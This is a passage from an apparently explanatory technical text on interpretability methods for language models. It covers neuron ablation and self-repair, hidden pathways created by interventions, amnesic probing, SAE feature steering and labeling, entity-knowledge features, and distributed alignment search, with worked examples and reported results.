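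### Single neurons that do change the output

More recent studies have found individual neurons with large effects in bigger models. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one fact. They measured the margin by which the model preferred the correct verdict, then swapped neuron activity between the two statements.

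In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping one neuron in layer 18 removed 53% of the margin. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, swapping two neurons removed 54% to 57% of it. The Llama neuron's output weights raise the scores of "true" and "yes" and lower the score of "false", so its effect matches an output-side label.

An IIA test could easily have missed this neuron, because the original verdict still led on average, with 47% of its margin remaining. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring $\Delta/m_0$, where $m_0$ is the original margin between the right answer and an alternative, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which an intervention reduces it. The ratio is 0 for no effect and 1 for a tie, and only values above 1 change the answer. The Llama neuron would score 0.53.

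Changing a single neuron's activation can sometimes change the model's answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that is active on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most examples by scaling this neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2.

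These results are compatible with the audit of GPT-2 XL. The 2026 studies started from neurons that already looked important for one task, whereas Huang and colleagues started from labels and tested whether the labels identified such neurons. The truth neurons also come from a single task with a fixed prompt, so their role in other tasks or with other prompts is unknown.

### Removing a neuron's contribution

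Ablation removes a unit's contribution to see what the model does without it. Later layers still take a value from the unit as input, so researchers have to choose a replacement for its activation. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input, usually one chosen at random.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero isn't always neutral. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and the model uses this difference to reach a verdict. Setting it to 0 pushes the model towards "false" on both statements instead of removing the information, because 0 is even further from the "true" value than 1 is. Replacing it with the average, 2, removes the difference without favouring either value.

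Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose. If $a$ is the neuron's normal activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, and $v$ the replacement value, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 swaps their values. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for a pair whose activations are close together. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other input is drawn.

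A good ablation experiment also checks that the damage is specific. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on groups of neurons that are active mainly in one language. The researchers set each group to its average activation on other languages and gave the model a reading test on which guessing scores 25%. Ablation lowered the score in the target language by about 5 percentage points for both Llama-3.1-8B, which normally scored 47.0%, and SmolLM3-3B. This was 22% of Llama's lead over guessing and 27% of SmolLM3's. No other language lost more than 2.4 points, so the neurons were not just generally important. The effect for Chinese was close to zero because the method had assigned nearly all the Chinese neurons to a group shared with Japanese.

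### Why no effect doesn't mean no use

Ablating a neuron may not change a model's output even if the model relies on that neuron. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to the model's score for a year as the next token, and neuron B interacts with A in one of three ways. The table shows the resulting score.

| Arrangement | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: A and B each supply 1, but the total cannot exceed 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
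| Backup: B supplies 0.7, but only when A is missing | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterweight: B subtracts 0.7 of whatever A supplies | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If A and B are copies, removing only one of them has no effect. A researcher who tests neurons one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither, although it needs at least one of them to produce the year. Swapping in only A's value from a month prompt has the same problem, because B still carries the signal from the year prompt.

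When A has a backup or a counterweight, removing A lowers the score by only 0.3, even though A itself supplies 1. Researchers call this self-repair, because later parts of the network make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model and named it the Hydra effect.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, even though removing an important layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the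 network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the separate parts that make up an attention layer, on a million tokens of ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

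Self-repair occurred in many later layers across several families of models, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore have no standard correction to apply to an ablation result.

Some of the repair happens without a backup, because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against zero ablation because it can change the stream's size most.

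They also found neurons that act as counterweights, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that counterweights are the main explanation. A backup would switch on once enough of the signal had gone, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal. The team changed the truth neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For 68 units, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Ablation reduced opposition that was already present in the intact model. The units were all chosen for their links to words about truth, so backups may still matter elsewhere.

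Ablating neurons in groups could help, but the number of possible groups is enormous. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation can still identify the most important parts of a network. It is less reliable for parts with smaller effects, which probably include most single neurons.

### Why an effect doesn't always mean use

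Interventions can also produce effects that don't occur when the model runs normally. Replacing one neuron's activity without changing the rest of the state may create a combination that no text would produce.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that when replacing neurons' activity, it is hard to avoid creating states that don't occur naturally. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Such copying eventually produces a state outside almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

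For example, the two copies from earlier, A and B, are both 1 when ordinary text contains a year and both 0 when it doesn't. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0, A - B)$ and makes the model more likely to produce a year. Since A and B are equal on ordinary text, this unit never fires there. If a researcher copies A's value from a year prompt into a month prompt, A becomes 1 while B stays at 0, so the unit fires and the model produces a year. The researcher would have predicted this result from the label, but the model never uses that pathway on ordinary text.

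Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway and built a small network that has one. They moved examples from one class to another by adding the average difference between the classes. This changed the network's decision in both of their test cases, but in one of them only because it activated a unit that was inactive on every natural input. An unnatural state can also be harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect what later layers compute. It may also look harmless on one prompt but change the answer on another, and a test on a narrow set of prompts would miss that change.

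Discarding edited states that are too far from natural ones can remove the wrong interventions. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. In a task about pronouns, the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were, so filtering by distance would have tended to remove the genuine ones.

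A better check was to force later neurons back into their natural range, meaning the values they take on ordinary inputs, and see whether the effect survived. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on activity outside this range. But when Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept every neuron within its natural range and made only the combination of values unusual, the check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes. Their interventions also edited the model's whole state at a token rather than single neurons, so the 0.8% figure may not apply to single-neuron swaps.

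### Removing a concept from the whole state

If many neurons share a concept, removing them one at a time may never reveal that the model uses it. Amnesic probing (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) instead removes the concept from the whole activation vector. The researchers train a linear probe for a property, such as a word's part of speech, delete the directions the probe relies on, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.

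They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which normally predicted the right word 94% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
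| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase more accurately than a word's grammatical relation, yet removing information about phrase boundaries did not harm word prediction. The last layer therefore encodes phrase boundaries without using them to predict words, although Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may use them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed word prediction.

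The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because deleting 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random deletion did more damage than the targeted deletion for both grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech.

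They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average vector and the average of the rest. LEACE calculates a single edit that provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property. With mean projection, word accuracy fell to 79% for grammatical relations, 65% for detailed parts of speech and 87% for basic ones. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 87%, 71% and 90%, in the same order. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94% in every case.

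BERT therefore uses grammatical information to predict words, but its predictions depend on it far less than the original drop from 94% to 7% suggested. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its final step, accuracy rose to about 97%. The removal method can also change where a concept seems to matter. In *LEACE* (2023), removing part-of-speech information from BERT had the greatest effect at layer 11 with the new method, but at layer 6 with the original one. All of these methods remove only what a linear classifier can detect, so a model may still use a property it encodes nonlinearly.

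## Steering a feature and testing whether the model uses it

Steering is a common way to test what an SAE feature does to a model's output. For example, someone might amplify a "war" feature and find that the model starts writing about war. Showing that the model uses this feature whenever it writes about war would take more evidence, because the amplified values may be far larger than any that ordinary text produces.

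### Testing the two sides of a label separately

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write output-side descriptions of a feature from the tokens it promotes. They test every description on both the input side and the output side.

In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the feature's peak activation is higher on average for the sentences meant to activate it. This test is easy to pass because the comparison sentences are unrelated to the description. For example, the description "years" would pass even if the feature fires on any number.

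In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature held at each of four strengths, which produces 12 short texts. The researchers do the same with two random features, and a judge model tries to pick the set of texts that fits the description. Guessing would score 33%. The best methods reached about 66% for features in the residual stream and 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers.

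Descriptions from activating passages usually scored higher on the input-side test, and descriptions from output tokens usually scored higher on the output-side test, with gaps as large as 15% to 30%. For Gemma-2, combining them improved both results by 6% to 10% over the best single method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that two accurate descriptions of a feature can differ. They compared the two descriptions of 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-side description was a more general version of the other, and for another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

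Output-side methods also do not require a search for text that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired in the public data and wrote prompts from the tokens those features promote. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features, usually with a single token after the start-of-text marker. However, a list of tokens cannot describe a feature that is not naturally expressed in words, such as one that tracks position in a text.

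A polysemantic neuron may need several descriptions of its effects on the output. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights into parts that each favour a small set of tokens. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of the parts' descriptions passed an input test with 40 sentences of each kind, compared with 33% to 49% for parts taken from SAEs. Removing one part from the weights selectively turned off the behaviour given in its description.

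### Four ways for a description to fail

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each description four scores between 0 and 1, because a single pass or fail shows little about what is wrong with a description.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether passages written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does |
| Responsiveness | Whether existing passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than those that don't |
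| Purity | Whether the feature's strongest activations all fall on the concept |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, $|2P(a_c > a_n) - 1|$, where $P(a_c > a_n)$ is the chance that a passage with the concept activates the feature more strongly than one without it. Purity is the average precision over all activation thresholds. For faithfulness, the researchers multiply the feature's activation by several factors while the model continues random passages. If $R_k$ is the share of continuations that contain the concept at factor $k$, and $R_0$ is the share with the feature at zero, then

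$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max\left(\max_k R_k - R_0,\ 0\right)}{1 - R_0}.$$

If the concept appears in 5% of continuations at a factor of zero and in 24% at the best factor, the score is 0.19/0.95 = 0.20. Of the four claims about a unit, this score measures control, so a high score does not establish that the explanation is faithful in the wider sense of being true of what the model computes.

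The pattern of scores helps locate the error in a label. One feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, but its clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts rarely uses the idiom. Another feature fires on "each" and many unrelated words, which lowers clarity and purity. If a label correctly names the main concept of a polysemantic feature, only purity is low. A label that is too broad lowers responsiveness and purity.

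Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with labels from different sources:

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, from activating passages | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Their own method, from activating passages | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Tokens favoured by the feature's direction | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

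The output-side labels were best at predicting the feature's effect and worse at predicting its activity, as in the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Choosing labels by simulation score did not solve the problem, since the top 10% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by that score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

Neurons in the same Gemma layer had a faithfulness of only 0.01, but the comparison with SAE features is uneven. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation on a random passage, so an inactive neuron stayed inactive, whereas for SAE features they scaled the largest activation in the dataset. The score also uses the best result from several steering strengths, so chance increases can make a label look more faithful. It misses features that suppress a concept, and it does not check whether the steered text still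 makes sense.

### How to edit one feature

Researchers steer with an SAE feature by adding its decoder direction $d$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's internal state $h$, which gives $h + \alpha d$. They can also change the feature's entry in the SAE's code from $z$ to a chosen value $z'$.

An SAE never rebuilds the state perfectly. With its offset $b$ and decoder matrix $D$, the state is $h = b + Dz + e$, where $e$ is the part that the SAE misses. If researchers replace the state with the edited reconstruction $b + Dz'$, they remove $e$ along with making the edit. Suppose that losing $e$ lowers the right answer's score by 0.8 and the edit itself lowers it by 0.1. The score drops by about 0.9, and the feature appears nine times as important as it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

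$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

The state now changes only along the decoder directions of the edited features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) instead compares the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. This subtracts the damage from losing $e$, but it measures the feature's effect in a model that is already damaged. Neither method guarantees that ordinary text could produce the edited state.

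A careful steering experiment supports a causal claim. If adding a feature's direction makes the model write about war, and adding a random direction of the same length doesn't, the later layers respond specifically to the feature's direction. Anyone who wants the model to write about war can add that direction, whether or not the model normally relies on it.

Steering can also correct a description based on coincidence. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) show a vision-language model a blank white image, add one feature's direction inside its image encoder, and ask the model what it sees. For one feature, the most activating images led to a description of a bird on a branch with blossoms. Steering produced a description of tangled branches with berries, so the bird probably just appeared often in images that activated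 the feature. On average, though, steering alone gave worse descriptions than the top images did. In Gemma 3, a picture generated from the description activated the feature more than a random image did with probability 0.68 for steering alone, 0.79 for top images with activation heatmaps, and 0.84 for both methods combined.

### A feature that steers but does little at natural values

Che and Li examined a well-known pair of features that Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and two colleagues had reported in 2025. Ferrando's team had asked Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched an SAE for features that separated the two groups at the last token of the name, and found one that was more active on known entities and another that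 was more active on unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer nearly every question about unknown entities, while steering with the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who did not exist.

Che and Li reproduced much of this in the chat version of the model. On 800 new entities, the known-entity feature ranked a random known–unknown pair correctly with probability 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with probability 0.75. Steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79% of 400, with a rise of between 42 and 52 percentage points for each type of entity. The original study detected declined questions by matching phrases, and by that rule the steered share would have been 92%.

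The unknown-entity feature had a median activation of about 5 on these kinds of questions and never exceeded 32. The published steering pushed it to about 118. Che and Li therefore took 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the feature to one of two values, at the last token of the name only:

| Value of the feature | Questions declined | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% | |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural range | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
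| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The natural value's effect is 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The right comparison is 12.0 points rather than the 46 from the published steering, because the published method edits every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

The known-entity feature failed a similar test. Across 500 pairs of names, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Replacing the model's whole state at the rare name with its state at the common name recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so the feature did not carry the useful information present at that location.

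These null results would mean little if edits within the natural range never changed behaviour. Che and Li tested this by setting a direction associated with refusing instructions to its average value on refusal prompts, which raised refusals by 29 points.

### Installation, removal and rescue

To compare features across tasks, Che and Li express each effect as a fraction of a difference that occurs naturally. Let $c_1$ be a prompt on which the behaviour is common, here a question about an unknown entity, and $c_0$ a matching question about a known one. The feature has the value $Z_1$ on the first and $Z_0$ on the second. $Y_{ij}$ is the average behaviour on prompts of type $c_i$ with the feature set to $Z_j$. For example, $Y_{01}$ is the share of known-entity questions that the model declines when the feature has its value from the matching unknown-entity question. The natural contrast is

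$$\Delta = Y_{11} - Y_{00}.$$

Installation copies $Z_1$ into the known-entity prompt and measures how much of the contrast appears. Removal copies $Z_0$ into the unknown-entity prompt and measures how much disappears:

$$\text{Installation} = \frac{Y_{01} - Y_{00}}{\Delta} \qquad \text{Removal} = \frac{Y_{11} - Y_{10}}{\Delta}$$

Downstream rescue starts by damaging an earlier part of the model in a way that weakens both the feature and the behaviour. The researchers then restore only the feature to its natural value, leaving the damage in place. If $Y_U$ is the average behaviour after the damage and $Y_{U+R}$ the average after the restoration, the rescued fraction is

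$$\text{Rescue} = \frac{Y_{U+R} - Y_U}{Y_{11} - Y_U}.$$

Installation measures sufficiency. Use is the larger of removal and rescue, since each can miss a feature that the model relies on.

The researchers tested the unknown-entity feature on 148 matched pairs of questions. The model declined 86 of the unknown-entity questions and 45 of the known-entity ones, so the natural contrast was 41 questions, or 27.7 percentage points. Installing the feature's value turned 13 answers into refusals and 8 refusals into answers. The net gain of 5 refusals is 3.4 percentage points, or 12.2% of the natural contrast.

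Che and Li applied the same measures to several other representations. One is a set of 147 SAE features that an earlier study had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For these features, they measured the model's preference for "is" over "are" after prompts such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", as a difference in scores. The Llama and Gemma directions are the average difference between each model's states on known and unknown entities.

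| Representation | Natural contrast | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 7.32 score units | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 points | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

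The agreement features come close to fully explaining the behaviour, at least on these prompts. Che and Li tested them on new nouns because the original study's test sentences reused the nouns it had used to pick the features. Random sets of the same number of features, with similar firing rates, shifted the preference by at most 0.65 of the 7.32 units.

### Why the measures disagree

Adding the Llama direction is almost enough on its own to produce the behaviour, but removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing the direction has a much larger effect than adding it. Both patterns can arise in a simple network that declines to answer based on two signals. If either signal is enough, adding one to a known-entity prompt makes the network decline, but removing one from an unknown-entity prompt changes nothing because the other remains. If the network needs both signals, removing one stops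 it from declining, and adding one does nothing.

Llama's low removal score fits the first arrangement, but its low rescue score does not, because restoring one of two interchangeable signals after damage to both should recover most of the behaviour. After the damage, Llama declined 50 fewer questions out of 400, and restoring the direction brought back only 13. Che and Li suggest that self-repair in later layers could make the effects of both removal and rescue look too small. The damage may also act through routes that the direction does not affect, which seems to be the main reason for Gemma's low rescue score.

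The tests also covered only one layer and token, but the model may spread a computation over many. For example, removing the refusal direction at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

### Writing the value into the model

Setting a feature to the same value can give different results, depending on how the value is written into the model's state. Che and Li tried two methods on the agreement features. The decoder method adds the requested change along each feature's decoder direction. These directions overlap, so encoding the edited state with the SAE gives values slightly different from the requested ones. The encoder method searches for a change to the state that makes the SAE's encoding match the requested values almost exactly.

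| Method | Installation | Removal | Rescue | Average error in the verb preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Encoder | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1.48 |

The encoder method matched the feature values far more closely but did worse on installation and rescue. This is possible because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the feature values the SAE computes from it. The difference between the methods showed up only in the size of the verb preference. Interchange intervention accuracy would not have detected it, since both methods produced the right preferred verb in about 99% of the 232 pairs.

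To raise the SAE's reading of the unknown-entity feature by one unit, Che and Li had to add about 3.5 units along its decoder direction. The resulting reading was natural in the sense that it occurs on ordinary text, but the model's full internal state may not have been, and an unnatural state could activate a dormant pathway.

The agreement and entity experiments also differed in scale. Che and Li edited 147 agreement features at six places in a tiny model, but only one entity feature at a time, so a larger group of entity features might have done better. The entity questions were also less well matched, because two films differ in much besides whether the model knows them, while "The nurse" and "The nurses" differ only in number. Finally, the intervals are wide. The installed fraction for the unknown-entity feature could be as high as 0.34, so the study rules out the feature as a nearly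 complete explanation but not as a moderate contributor.

### Predicting which features will have an effect

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually pick a few candidates before intervening, often those whose activity correlates best with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers that are always equal on natural inputs, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but editing it doesn't change the output. No amount of data from natural inputs could reveal which number the model uses.

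The model's gradient supplies the missing information. If $F(H)$ is the output for an internal state $H$, and an intervention changes the state by $\Delta(H)$, the expected effect is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right].$$

Estimating a steering effect from the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with the effect implied by a linear probe of each feature's activity, using four models and up to eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For features chosen by a statistical importance test, the gradient estimate was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's. For features chosen by the size of their probe coefficients, small steering steps had measured effects more than a hundred times smaller than the probe implied, and the gradient estimates closely matched those measurements.

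For ablations of single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The comparison puts the probe at some disadvantage, because it uses only the last token's activation and so predicts no change for features that fire only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

Gradients are less reliable for strong steering. When the researchers changed a feature by about its largest observed activation, the gradient nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times that amount, the measured effect differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half in most cases. The published steering of the unknown-entity feature reached nearly four times the feature's natural maximum, so a gradient might have predicted its effect poorly.

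Xie and Al-Moubayed seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about gradients. They scored SAE features in GPT-2 small for their importance in classifying the sentiment of film reviews, using two gradient-based methods and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. For the more complex of two classifiers, the three rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they correlated with the measured size of steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28 and did not predict the direction of the effects.

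The two studies can both be right because they explained different models. Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed applied their methods to separate classifiers trained on the SAE's features. These classifiers may rely on information that the language model encodes but doesn't use. Agreement between several methods is therefore weak evidence about what the language model uses if they all explain the same substitute for it.

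Features that respond selectively to a concept can still steer the model weakly, whether people or AI agents select them. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, among 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. At separating texts about the concept from similar texts, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 and features chosen by experts scored 98.9. For steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the expert features 57.8, after subtracting the effect of either no edit or a random direction, whichever was stronger. Part of the experts' lead in steering may be because some of their features came from public presets for steering.

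A feature's effect may be large and well measured on some inputs but absent on others. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that steering can work on some examples and fail or have side effects on others. They describe a refusal feature, identified from chat-formatted text, that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. The data may also leave a feature's meaning ambiguous. If every doctor in a collection is male and every man is a doctor, a feature for "doctor" and a feature for "male" would respond to the same people, and steering either one might make a translation masculine. Separating the two explanations requires examples with female doctors or men in other jobs.

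## When a learned subspace changes the output for the wrong reason

In the steering experiments, researchers took directions from SAEs or from differences between averages, then measured their effect on the output. Researchers can also train a direction so that swapping its value between two inputs changes the output as an explanation predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for this, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS can find a concept spread over many neurons, but because its training rewards changes in the output, it can also settle on a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

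### How DAS finds a direction

Geiger and colleagues start with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. Its two neurons compute

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and the answer is "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Suppose the explanation is that the first neuron stands for $x_1$. Copying its value from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1) should then make the answer "true". The copied value is 0.60 and the second neuron stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the answer is still "false".

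The network does represent $x_1$, but along the direction $v = (0.94, 0.34)$, since $v \cdot h = x_1$. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states on the base and source inputs, and $v$ has length 1, a swap along $v$ gives the state

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v.$$

This changes the state's component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. In the example, $h'$ is (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes "true". For a subspace with several dimensions, the columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and the new state is $h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b)$.

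In a real network nobody knows $v$ in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm with named variables, then picks a variable, a place in the network and a number of dimensions.
2. Each training example pairs a base input with a source input. Its label is the algorithm's output on the base input when the chosen variable has its value from the source input.
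3. The network runs on the base input with the swap in place. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to make the label more probable, usually by minimising the cross-entropy $-\log p(\text{label})$. The network's own weights stay frozen.
4. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), ideally on pairs that were not in the training set.

A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns the number of dimensions.

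DAS can reject an explanation. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to detect when two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. For the explanation that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best group of neurons from a brute-force search reached 60%. For the explanation that the network stores the identity of the first object, DAS stayed between 49% and 55%, about chance.

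They also ran DAS on untrained networks that solved the task no better than chance. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was much larger than the input, even though no part of the network had learned to compare anything. A search through enough random directions will find some that happen to change the output as intended.

### A direction made from two units that carry no signal

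A more specific problem arises in trained networks. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates it with a toy network that has three hidden units. The network multiplies its input $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1), so the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$. It then multiplies that state by the weights (0, 2, 1) and adds the results, so the output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$.

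Only the third unit passes the input on to the output. The first unit also varies with the input, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input but would change the output if something made it active.

The base input is now 1 and the source is 3. The direction halfway between the first two units is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The dot product $v \cdot h$ is $3/\sqrt{2}$ for the source and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the base, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ to the base state.

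| Run | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 3 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Input 1, first unit from input 3 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 1, second unit from input 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 1, third unit from input 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Input 1, swap along $v$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Swapping either of the first two units alone has no effect on the output. Swapping along their sum has exactly the same effect as swapping the third unit, because it changes the dormant unit according to how the inputs differ on the disconnected unit. IIA would be perfect for both directions, so DAS would not favor the third unit.

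### The same pattern in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and the text stops before that person's name. The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. An earlier analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but the analysis found no significant contribution from it.

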